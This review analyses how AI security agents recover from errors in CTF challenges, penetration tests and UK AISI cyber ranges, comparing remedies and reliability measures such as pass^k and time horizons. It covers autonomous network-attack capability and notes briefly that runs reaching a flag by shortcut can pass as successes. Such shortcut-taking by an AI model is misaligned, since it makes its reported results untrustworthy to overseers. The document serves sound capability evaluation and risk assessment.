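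The judges also looked for "meaningful adaptation", which requires a new hypothesis, new evidence or a substantially different strategy. Changing a command or tool while keeping the failed assumption doesn't count. In 92 of 115 judgments on the same 23 runs, they found no meaningful adaptation. This supports Shanghai AI Lab's description of agents that repeat a flawed process, and it comes from newer models at their best. In one clear exception, Opus 4.5 abandoned a failing method, switched to a different one and completed the objective.

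No human checked these judgments, and the judges often disagreed. In 11 of the 23 runs, three or fewer judges chose the leading diagnosis, so it might no longer lead if it lost one vote. The results are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for estimating how often each cause occurs.

### Can extra budget rescue few failures and still help?

Benkraouda and colleagues found that agents given a larger budget succeeded on 10% to 14% of the failed runs they retried. UK AISI found that success on its security tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens. Both findings can be true, because the first is a share of failed runs and the second is a change in the success rate across all tasks.

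The low rescue rates don't contradict steady gains from larger budgets, because the two are close when measured in percentage points per doubling of the budget. Opus 4.7's four rescues would add about 4.5 points to its success rate across 88 challenges, and GPT-5's three would add about 3.4. Going from $3 to $5 is about three-quarters of a doubling, so these gains come to roughly 6 and 5 points per doubling. In UK AISI's tests, 8% of tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which is about 3.4 points per doubling. The figures for Opus and GPT-5 are probably too high, since they include failures that became successes but not successes that a second run might have lost.

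Different descriptions of similar reductions in failures add to the apparent conflict. Extra documentation removed about 15% of one penetration-testing agent's failures, which the researchers call a 41% relative improvement. Benkraouda and colleagues describe a competence wall when extra money removed 14% of Opus 4.7's budget failures.

The experiments also differ in ways that could make one curve flatten sooner than the other:

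| | Benkraouda and colleagues | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 4.5 to 4.7, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | Released up to November 2025 |
| Increase in budget | $3 to $5 | Up to 50 million tokens, about $10 per run on average |
| Scaffold | Planner and executors | Agent with context compaction |
| Tasks | Reverse-engineering puzzles | Private security tasks, some of which take experts hours |

The choice of models is unlikely to explain much, because Benkraouda and colleagues included several newer models, and UK AISI found that newer models gained more from extra budget.

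The scaffold may matter more. On NYU-CTF, GPT-5 reanalysed the whole program an average of 9.6 times per run instead of reusing earlier results, while Opus 4.7 did so 1.4 times. An agent that spends its extra money repeating work will look as if it has reached the limit of its ability.

Task type probably matters too. A larger budget will help with a long task that has many manageable steps, but it may not help with a puzzle that depends on recognising one unfamiliar algorithm. Still, a long run can succeed even on a reverse-engineering puzzle. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved two of Nishizaka and colleagues' challenges that the other two agents had failed, one after 253 minutes and the other after 135. It was a different model, so time alone may not explain its success.

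García-Carrasco and colleagues' runs include both kinds of failure. On the four hardest tasks, one Qwen model solved 4 of 12 runs at full numerical precision and 8 of 12 at a lower precision that nearly doubled its speed. Two of the four extra solves would have taken more than the two hours allowed at the slower speed, so the time limit had led to an underestimate of the model's ability. The agent that submitted 243 files with the same wrong byte also ran out of time, but there is little reason to think a third hour would have helped.

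A larger version of the rescue test could show which kind of failure is more common in reverse engineering. If agents fail because they don't understand the program, success should level off soon after $5. If they fail because they search slowly or badly, success should keep rising. Rerunning Opus 4.7's 28 budget failures once at $3 and once at $48, four doublings higher, would cost at most $1,428. The $3 runs would show how many of these failures succeed on a fresh start without a larger budget.

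## Test what helps agents recover

Prompts to persist and larger budgets rescued only 10% to 15% of the failed runs that Benkraouda and colleagues retried. Researchers have also tried changing how agents choose actions, dividing the work among several roles, adjusting the model's settings, and training the model on runs that contain mistakes. Most of these remedies came with a higher solve rate, but it is harder to tell whether they improved recovery, because the solve rate also rises when an agent makes fewer mistakes or gets more tries.

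A fair test runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the remedy. Both conditions get the same total budget, which covers everything the remedy uses, such as calls to a planner or a critic. Without the remedy, the agent uses its budget for plain restarts. For each condition, the evaluator reports both the share of tasks solved and the share of errors the agent fixed.

### How extra tries can look like better correction

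Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of ten puzzles in one run. A developer allows up to three runs per puzzle and adds a critic, a second model that reads each failed run and writes advice for the next one. The advice is useless, so every run still has a 20% chance of success.

The agent now solves an average of 10 × (1 − 0.8³) = 4.9 puzzles instead of 2, and 2.9 of those solves follow a failure. The critic appears to have taught the agent to correct itself.

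| Set-up | Expected solves | Solves after a failed first try |
|---|---|---|
| One plain run | 2.0 | 0 |
| Three plain restarts | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Three tries with useless advice | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Three tries with advice that raises later chances to 30% | 6.1 | 4.1 |

Only a comparison with the restarts shows that the same solves would have happened without the critic. Counting the solves that follow a failure would miss this mistake. Even the good advice adds only 1.2 solved puzzles, not the 4.1 that a comparison with a single run would suggest. The comparison should also account for the critic's tokens. If two rounds of advice use as many tokens as one run, the control should get a fourth restart. It would then solve 5.9 puzzles, and almost none of the benefit would remain.

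Restarts can serve as a control only if the environment can be reset to its original state. CTF challenges usually allow this, but many real systems do not. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* contrasts a program on the agent's own computer, which the agent can examine repeatedly, with a login page that locks the account after several failures.

### Revising the scaffold after a failure

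In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test on security tasks. After each failed run, a model summarises the log, lists the likely causes of failure and scores how far the agent got. It then edits the agent's scaffold, for example by rewriting the system prompt, changing how the agent sees command output, or adding to a library of written skills. The next round starts from the most promising versions, up to a total of 16 runs per task. As a control, the researchers ran the unmodified agent 16 times.

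The tests covered four open models on CTF challenges, penetration-testing scenarios and two versions of a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. With plain restarts, going from 4 runs to 16 raised the solve rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The revised agents' solve rate was 13.6 points higher than that of the 16 restarts, and they did better in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. They also used 17.5% fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

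But variety might explain part of the gain. The restarts all used the same scaffold, while the revised agents differed, and a varied group might solve more tasks even without anyone reading the failed logs. A control with random edits would separate the effect of variety from the effect of reading the logs. The method also revises agents between runs, so it shows that failures contain useful information, but not that an agent can use that information before its run ends.

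Written notes helped less reliably. ACE, an older method, keeps a playbook of lessons for the agent to read. Given 16 tries and one playbook per task, Kimi K2.5 solved 43.2% of the CTF challenges with ACE, compared with 39.6% with plain restarts. ACE also did better on one version of the vulnerability benchmark (27.5% against 20.0%) but worse on penetration testing (54.5% against 60.6%), a gap of only two tasks.

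*CyberEvolver* also compares agents with unequal numbers of tries in its main results. Agents designed by human experts got four tries per task, while the self-revising agent got up to 16. Fan and colleagues argue that more tries would have added little. That was true of their original agent on average, but in one combination it gained 5.4 points between its fourth try and its sixteenth.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* compared several remedies, each with the same small budget of eight GPU-hours, using an older open model on the high-school-level InterCode challenges. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better there than repeating the run. It is encouraging that both studies found an advantage over plain repetition, since they used very different models and methods.

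### Considering several actions before choosing

An agent that acts on its first idea may never get to a better one. *Automatizing Cybersecurity via LLMs* (Hasırcıoğlu, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025), a poster from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a method called action diversity that is intended to prevent this. A planner divides the challenge into steps. For each step, the agent proposes ten possible actions, estimates the value and chance of success of each, and picks one. If the action fails, the agent proposes another ten.

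Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 15 of 31 challenges, including all ten that earlier agents had solved. But the earlier agents had different scaffolds and limits, and the new one ran only once per challenge, for up to half an hour. The choice of challenges also favoured the new agent. For the high-school-level set, the researchers picked several challenges because Turtayev and colleagues' agent had failed them. The new agent could not do worse than the old one on those challenges, and two of its five extra solves were among them. The old agent might also have solved some of them on a second run.

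During development, the researchers noticed that the additional challenges became solvable after they introduced the ten-action prompt. This is some evidence that the prompt helped, but it also means they developed the agent on challenges they later used to test it.

Even if the method works, it may not do so by helping agents recover. Weighing ten actions in advance can prevent a mistake, which would raise first-try success. Proposing ten more after a failure could help the agent change strategy, but the poster reports only solves. A better test would compare one proposed action with ten at the same token budget, over several runs, and count how often changing strategy after a failure led to the flag.

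### Planner, executor and evaluator

Another common remedy is to divide the work among specialised roles. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs: A Second Look* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs on 30 web challenges that the researchers had first solved by hand. In the simplest design, a single executor does everything. The second adds an evaluator, which scores each proposed action before it runs and can send it back up to three times. The third also has a planner, which explores the website and writes a plan for the other two to follow.

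All three designs used GPT-5, with three runs per challenge and at most 50 steps per run. For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 once per challenge.

| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 min |
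| Executor and evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 min |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 min |
| Claude Code | 19 | not tested | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 4.7 min |

The added roles did not let GPT-5 solve any more challenges, but they made it more consistent. Solving at most 19 challenges per run would give 57 successes over three runs, and the full design reached 53. The full design also cost less than the single executor, so a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. However, it took almost three times as long, which would matter under a time limit.

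The full design used 24% fewer steps and cost 34% less than the single executor. Bouchari and colleagues describe these as savings on solvable challenges, but the percentages match the averages over all 30 challenges. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design, so the savings seem to come mostly from failed runs ending sooner, which is useful but isn't recovery, and partly from having more successful runs, which are short.

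The single executor sometimes failed to follow up on its discoveries. In one run, it found a way past a website's filter, then spent the rest of its steps searching image files for the flag. Bouchari and colleagues call this "scholar-like enumeration" and found that a plan reduced it.

There is less evidence that the evaluator helped agents get out of dead ends. Without a planner, it rejected more actions in unsolved runs than in solved ones, which the researchers take as a sign of loops between the executor and the evaluator. But unsolved runs were also longer, so they had more actions to reject. On medium challenges, it rejected about 14% of steps in solved runs and 16% in unsolved ones, and on easy challenges it rejected a smaller share in the unsolved runs. These figures don't show what happened after a rejection, and the evaluator checks commands before they run, so much of its benefit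 may again come from preventing dead ends.

### Is the ceiling of 19 a fundamental limit?

Bouchari and colleagues see the shared ceiling as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in how language models reason about security, rather than of weaknesses in the agents' design. The agents did fail mostly on the same kinds of challenge. In 7 of the 11 unsolved challenges, the planner never identified the vulnerability. When the weakness was in a website's business rules, for instance, the agents kept looking for standard technical flaws.

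Missing equipment better explains some of the other failures. Three of the 11 challenges required a browser to display a page and run its code, and none of the agents had one. The planner had recognised the vulnerability in all three. With a browser, the same models might have solved up to 22 challenges. Another challenge required nearly simultaneous actions, but the researchers' own agents issued one command at a time.

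The maximum number of solves also depended on the model. With the single-executor design, GPT-4.1 solved only 9 challenges and GPT-5 solved 19. The agents didn't all get the same number of runs, either. The GPT-5 designs needed the best of three runs to reach 19, and averaged between 15 and 17.7 solves per pass through the 30 challenges. Claude Code reached 19 in its only pass and might well have solved others with two more.

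Shared failures are weak evidence of a shared flaw in reasoning, because all agents tend to fail hard challenges. One of the failed challenges was a blind SQL injection, which requires the agent to infer hidden data from small differences in a website's responses. Fan and colleagues' original agent also failed a challenge of this kind, spending its entire budget on a dead end. Only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved that challenge. After three rounds of revision, the agent solved it in 18 steps. The two challenges differ, but language models can evidently solve this kind of problem.

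The seven unidentified vulnerabilities are the best evidence of a limit in reasoning, though only for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A rerun could provide a browser and support for simultaneous actions, give every agent three runs, and include a newer model. Telling the agents what type of vulnerability to look for would then show whether they had failed only because they didn't recognize it. If newer models still failed the same challenges with these tools, that would be much stronger evidence of a fundamental limit.

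### Temperature and other settings

Some settings might affect recovery without any change to the agent's design. A higher temperature, for example, adds randomness that could help a model leave a dead end or make it abandon a good plan. Shao, Rani and colleagues tested temperature, the maximum number of tokens, and top-p, which excludes unlikely words from the model's choices, in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025, later published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence). They ran D-CIPHER, the same scaffold Benkraouda and colleagues used, on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges.

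Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at 38 solved challenges in each of three comparisons, at the highest temperature, the highest top-p, and the middle token limit of 4,096. Those values were the scaffold's defaults, so the three peaks probably come from the same 50 runs. At most other top-p values, the model solved 32 to 34. The defaults may be better, but one lucky set of runs would make them look best in all three comparisons. Repeating the defaults would take only 50 more runs and could show whether they are better.

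The best settings also varied between models. GPT-4.1 did slightly better at a temperature of 0.6 than at the default of 1.0. Its score fell from 20 solves to 10 when the token limit doubled to 8,192, which the researchers attribute to long, unfocused output. Evaluators who tune an agent should tune the control just as carefully, or they may credit the remedy with gains that came from better settings.

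To measure more than whether agents solved the challenges, the researchers built CTFJudge, which uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare a summary of the agent's log with an expert's solution. It scores six skills, including adaptability, or how well the agent handles unexpected situations. Adaptability, efficiency and exploitation scored much lower in failed runs than in successful ones, while reconnaissance and understanding of the vulnerability differed little. These scores seem to conflict with Bouchari and colleagues' finding that recognition was the main obstacle, and with the judge's own list of reasons for failure, in which the most common entry is a gap in knowledge or expertise.

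Adaptability is the closest of the six scores to a measure of recovery, but it has two weaknesses. A judge that can tell from the log that a run failed may mark the agent down for that alone. An agent may also lose points for finding a valid route that the expert didn't take. Shao, Rani and colleagues compare the settings only by how many challenges the agents solved, so the higher temperature may have helped Claude recover, helped it avoid errors, or done neither.

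### Training on mistakes and repairs

Training can change what a model does, while prompts and scaffolds can only draw on what it already does. Training has improved recent security agents a lot, but most of the evidence is about whether they solve challenges, not whether they recover from mistakes.

In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model played a CTF contestant while another, which had a published solution, imitated the computer's replies. The second model could give brief hints when the first made repeated mistakes. The 9,464 training runs they produced deliberately included failed attempts, debugging and changes of approach. Training on these runs raised the average solve rate of Qwen3-32B on three CTF benchmarks from 22.0% to 33.4%. Smaller trained models also solved more than their untrained versions when both got the same number of runs, up to five. *Cyber-Zero*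 describes trained agents as making progress "without getting stuck", but it reports solve rates, which don't directly measure whether agents get stuck.

The same team's *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used only 486 runs, all of which captured the flag in a working environment. The same Qwen model reached 31.9%, nearly as much. Successful runs can contain plenty of mistakes, so this doesn't show that examples of mistakes are unnecessary. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out another problem with such data, which is that a run that reached the flag by a shortcut can become a training example because the flag is the only check.

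In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own actions, and say that it teaches "error self-correction". After two stages of training, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 6 of 40 *Cybench* tasks, up from 3, with three runs per task, and used 31% fewer tokens. But the second-stage rewards don't specifically favour correction. A command that works adds 0.1 points and one that fails subtracts 0.1, so making a mistake and fixing it earns nothing, while getting the command right the first time earns 0.1. This training could easily teach the agent to make fewer errors instead of recovering from them. Counting errors and repairs before and after training would have shown whether the agent made fewer errors or recovered from more of them.

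*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026), a much larger effort, trained three open models on 164,269 verified runs. It again mainly reports solve rates, which rose by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% across several CTF sets.

The best evidence on correction comes from outside security. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to recover from its own failures on command-line tasks. They saved the computer's state at the end of failed runs and had a stronger model continue from there, told only that the earlier attempt had failed. The smaller model first learned from the successful continuations. It then trained by reinforcement learning on both ordinary tasks and a changing set of its own recent failures, making 16 attempts from each failure.

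| Training | Solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Examples of recovery only | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with practice from failures | 34.8% |

The model that had practised from failures solved about six more of the benchmark's 89 tasks than the one trained with standard reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues also had a language model judge whether agents had recovered from five kinds of error, and people checked its verdicts. The model that had practised from failures recovered more often from every kind. But it still recovered at most 32% of the time from each kind except misused commands, which tend to produce clear error messages.

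Some of the gain is probably unrelated to recovery. The full training also raised the model's score on a mathematics competition, which involves no computer to repair, from 73.3% to 93.3%. In the command-line tasks, the better model may also have made mistakes that were easier to fix than the other model's.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) tested more directly whether examples of mistakes teach more than clean examples, using agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. Each version of the training used 1,200 runs on the same 12 tasks, either error-free expert runs or successful runs that included failures and recoveries. The researchers concluded that error-free runs were not enough. In one version, they left the faulty actions visible but excluded them from what the model learned to imitate, so it could learn the repair without learning the mistake. An expert wrote the error-free runs and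 a teacher model produced the others, so the two sets may have differed in more than their errors.

The saved failures in *ReTerm* would allow a stricter test, and CTF challenges in resettable environments would be well suited to it. An evaluator could have the model with standard training and the one that had practised recovery continue the same failed runs, then compare each model's results with its own results when restarting from scratch. If practice improved continued runs more than fresh ones, it would have taught the agent to recover, not just to solve more challenges.

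## What recovery says about reliability

Recovery matters more on longer tasks. An agent can finish a short puzzle without making a mistake, but over dozens of steps it will almost certainly make some. Recovery also matters more when every run has to succeed than when one success is enough.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

The pass@k measure gives an agent credit if any of k runs succeeds. Its counterpart, *pass^k*, is the chance that all k independent runs succeed. If a single run succeeds with probability s, then:

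pass^k = sᵏ

For an agent that solves a task in 70% of runs, the two measures soon move far apart:

| Runs (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 3 | 97% | 34% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 3% |

To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, evaluators divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs, C(c, k), by the number of ways to choose any k runs, C(n, k). With 7 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

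Like pass@k, pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Two agents can both average 70% on ten tasks and have very different pass^10 scores. If one always solves the same seven tasks, its pass^10 is 70%. If the other has a 70% chance on every task, its pass^10 is about 3%. Real agents can be closer to the first. The coding agent in Shen and colleagues' study averaged 68% and had a pass^8 of 51%.

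A change to an agent can improve one measure without improving the other. For example, Bouchari and colleagues added a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5, which raised its pass^3 but not its pass@3.

### Why recovery matters more as tasks get longer

To see how recovery affects a long task, suppose it has n steps and the agent must get all of them right.

1. At each step, the agent makes an error with probability p.
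2. It recovers from an error with probability r, so a step ends in an uncorrected error with probability p(1 − r).
3. The step therefore ends well with probability 1 − p(1 − r).
4. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all n is:

success = (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 10% per step, this gives:

| Steps | No recovery (r = 0) | Half of errors fixed (r = 0.5) | Nine in ten fixed (r = 0.9) |
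|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 19.4% | 72.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

An agent's ability to fix its errors matters more on longer tasks. An agent with a 10% error rate per step makes an average of 3.2 errors in 32 steps, and fixing nine in ten leaves 0.32. It then succeeds about 21 times as often as an agent that fixes none, whereas on a one-step task it would do only slightly better.

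Measured recovery rates are lower than 0.9. On desktop tasks, Duan and colleagues found rates of 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With p still at 10%, those rates would give success rates of about 17% and 33% on a 32-step task. The 10% is an assumed figure and desktop tasks differ from hacking, but a moderate gain in recovery could apparently double the completion rate on a long task.

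In the formula, success depends only on the product p(1 − r), so an agent that errs on 10% of steps and fixes nine errors in ten completes as many tasks as one that errs on 1% of steps and fixes nothing. Finishing a long task therefore doesn't prove that an agent recovers well, but it does rule out frequent errors that the agent can't correct.

### Where the formula fails

**Errors are often related.** An agent that has misunderstood a system will probably go wrong at several steps for the same reason. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of its errors in the half of its runs where it understands the system, and only 10% in the other half. Its average recovery rate is 50%, which the formula converts to a 19% success rate on 32 steps. The actual success rate is 39%, because nearly all the successes come from the runs where the agent understood the system. Related errors also make retries less useful.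 Three tries at a failed step fix 78% of errors if each has an independent 40% chance of working, but only 40% if the agent makes essentially the same try each time.

An agent may take steps it can't undo, such as locking an account, deleting a file it needs or alerting a defender. If errors were irreversible at four of the 32 steps, the 72.5% in the table would fall to about 50%.

An agent also has to notice an error before it can deliberately fix it. If it notices 60% of its errors and fixes 90% of those, r is 0.54, and better repair alone could not raise r above 0.6. An unnoticed error may cause trouble several steps later, when it is harder to trace.

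The formula requires every step to succeed, so it is too pessimistic for the many tasks that have more than one route to the goal. It also leaves out the resources used in recovery, so it will be too optimistic if retries use up the budget.

### Chained attacks in PACEbench

In its February 2026 survey, Shanghai AI Lab reported how ten models did on PACEbench, its benchmark of autonomous attacks. The benchmark has 32 environments: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, 7 with several machines, 5 in which the agent must break into one machine to reach the next, and 3 behind a web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests. The agent got up to five runs at each environment, and the best run counted.

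Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. It scored 0.59 on single machines, 0.37 on groups of machines and 0.133 on chains. Qwen3-max matched its score on chains, and no model did better. According to the laboratory, no model completed a full chain. Some reached the first machine but stalled when they had to move to the next, because they lost track of the overall goal or didn't use what they had learned.

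The laboratory's formula marks each of the five chains as 1 or 0, so every score should be a multiple of 0.2. But the laboratory also reports a score of 0.133, or two fifteenths. It probably gave partial credit, perhaps for two stages out of fifteen. According to the text, no model succeeded on any defended target, but the table lists a score of 0.333, or one in three, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. Until the laboratory corrects the text or the table, we can't tell from these results whether the agents could get past a firewall.

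Shanghai AI Lab takes the chained results as a sign that agents can't plan over long horizons or adapt across stages, but the chance of failure at each link could compound to produce much the same results. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's 59% success rate on single machines applied to each link in a chain of three, it would complete about 21% of chains, and would complete none of five chains about a third of the time. This estimate is generous because it gives the agent its best of five runs at every link. The repeated stalls at the same transition do suggest that moving between machines was especially hard, but the scores alone don't show a separate weakness in planning.

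### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

UK AISI tests longer attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks of many machines. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal of partial progress. It therefore has to notice errors along the way itself.

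The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 and never finished.

These averages allow a rough test of the formula. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first uncorrected error, each average would imply a completion rate:

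| Model | Average steps completed | Expected full completions in 10 runs | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |

Both models finished less often than the formula predicts, though ten runs are too few to reject it. A few hard steps that stop many runs could explain the shortfall. If so, recovering more often at the easy steps would help little.

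AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. By the formula, going from the earlier Mythos Preview's three completions to six means uncorrected errors fell from about 3.7% of steps to 1.6%. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

The same version of Mythos Preview also became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, yet the model completed it half as often as the 32-step range. Its rate of uncorrected errors per step would have to be about 16%, ten times the rate on the 32-step range. Each range's designers decide what counts as a step, so evaluators can't use an error rate from one range to predict success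 on another.

### A range with no planted route

Both earlier ranges were weakly defended, and their designers had built a route through them. Zero Energy, the range UK AISI reported on in December 2026, has stronger security and no built-in route. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

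Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solve, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its ranges before. An agent that searches for a route nobody planted will presumably have to abandon some of its ideas, so this is probably the strongest sign yet that current agents recover during long runs. But this evidence doesn't include the number of errors and repairs, so nobody can say how much of Astra's improvement came from recovery and how much from making fewer mistakes.

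Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has a similar gap. One of its three test suites consists of multi-stage attacks and is meant to test recovery from intermediate failures, among other things. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite, but also on the other two, including one made up of short, well-defined tasks. Its higher score on the multi-stage suite may therefore come from being better at each step rather than from recovering better.

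The conditions on Zero Energy were also easier than those an intruder would face. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main differences. The range had automated security controls but no security team to respond, it was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than UK AISI intended. However, UK AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do and thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

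Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent's true success rate on this range is above about 78%. An agent with a 78% success rate would have an 8% chance of succeeding in all of its next ten runs. Showing a success rate above 99% would take about 300 consecutive successes, and those runs would still test only one network.

### Several tries at each step

Scores on ranges don't show what happens within a step. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) examined this more closely by having five models attack a simulated company network in two scenarios, one of nine steps and one of ten. A second copy of the same model judged whether the evidence showed that each step had succeeded. Some agents followed an expert's plan, while others wrote their own or worked from the goal alone.

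With the expert's plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all nine steps of the easier scenario, but they often needed several tries. One set-up step took four tries. The agent first got the syntax wrong, then lacked a permission, and succeeded only after reworking its approach. In another run, a single step took nine tries, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens.

These agents recovered within a run, and their models were only slightly newer than those in the 2025 test. Their recovery also shows why first-try success is a poor predictor of the final result. An agent whose first try failed half the time at each of nine steps would finish only 0.2% of runs without recovery, but 91% if it fixed 98% of those errors. The judge's verdict after every step probably helped, since the agents didn't have to notice each failure themselves.

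The logs also contain examples of the formula's weak points:

- **Related errors.** Some agents kept retrying with superficial changes and failed in the same way each time. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run spent about 260,000 tokens on 15 tries at a single step without success. If each try had an independent 20% chance of working, 15 failures in a row would happen only 3.5% of the time.
- **Errors that the agent didn't register.** Several agents carried on as if they had gained access they didn't have, even after the judge had marked the step as failed. In one case, this ended the run on a later machine.
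- **Alternative routes.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote itself a 20-step plan, failed one step that the rest seemed to depend on, and reached the goal another way.

We can't calculate pass^k from these results because Mamun and colleagues report only the best of several runs for each combination of model and method. Even in those best runs, no agent completed more than six of the harder scenario's ten steps with the expert's plan.

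### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Time horizons combine reliability and task length in one number. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon because the model has to succeed more often.

AISI estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes on its short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

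The step formula suggests that if uncorrected errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be 1.4% of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes would correspond to about 50 minutes at 50% reliability and 43 seconds at 99%. For the strongest models with 50 million tokens, an 80% horizon of 14 hours would shrink to about 38 minutes at 99%. UK AISI has not published these conversions, and the constant rate is only an assumption, but they illustrate that a model with a long 80% horizon may be nearly certain to succeed only on much shorter tasks.

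Better recovery lengthens every horizon in this formula by the same factor. Halving uncorrected errors doubles every horizon, whether the agent makes fewer errors or fixes more of them. That would fit UK AISI's November 2025 estimate that the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled every eight months.

In February 2026, the institute shortened its estimate of the 80% horizon's doubling time to 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. At that rate, horizons grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older rate. Leaving out any one model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. For software tasks, UK AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit research group.

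These trends don't show how much of the progress came from recovery. The token limit cuts off some late recoveries, so the horizons may understate recovery's contribution. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, which is too few to show how quickly the newest models become unreliable beyond that length.

The "80%" is also an average over tasks of a given length, so a model could reach it by solving 80% of those tasks every time and failing the rest every time. An operator could safely give that model the tasks it always solves, but would have to run each task repeatedly and compute its pass^k to identify them.

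### What attackers and operators need

A network attacker may need to succeed only once, so an agent that recovers poorly can still be dangerous if fresh runs are cheap. A model that finishes The Last Ones in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five runs and a 97% chance in ten. For misuse risk, evaluators should therefore look at pass@k and the cost of each success.

This reasoning assumes that a failed run doesn't hurt the next one's chances, which is true on a range that resets. On a real network, a failure might alert the defenders, who could close the route before the next try. The AI Security Institute warns that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. Against a well-defended target, pass@k could greatly overstate the chance of success. But an attacker with many possible targets could move on to another, so a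 low success rate against each is only limited reassurance.

A company that uses an agent to test or defend its own systems needs nearly every run to succeed. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.2%, and even at 60% it is only 8%. The company also often lacks the feedback that attackers and CTF players get. An intruder can usually tell whether a login worked, but an agent may get no sign that its security patch has left a hole. For such work, recovery without a grader's verdict is the better guide to reliability.

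Operators can make up for some of an agent's weakness by adding outside checks that catch its errors. An agent that has a 10% chance of error at each of 32 steps and fixes half its errors succeeds 19% of the time. If a person checks each step and catches four in five of the remaining errors in time to fix them, the success rate rises to 72.5%. This is a reason to place checks before any step that can't be undone. It also means that an agent too unreliable to work alone may still help a skilled person defend or attack a network.

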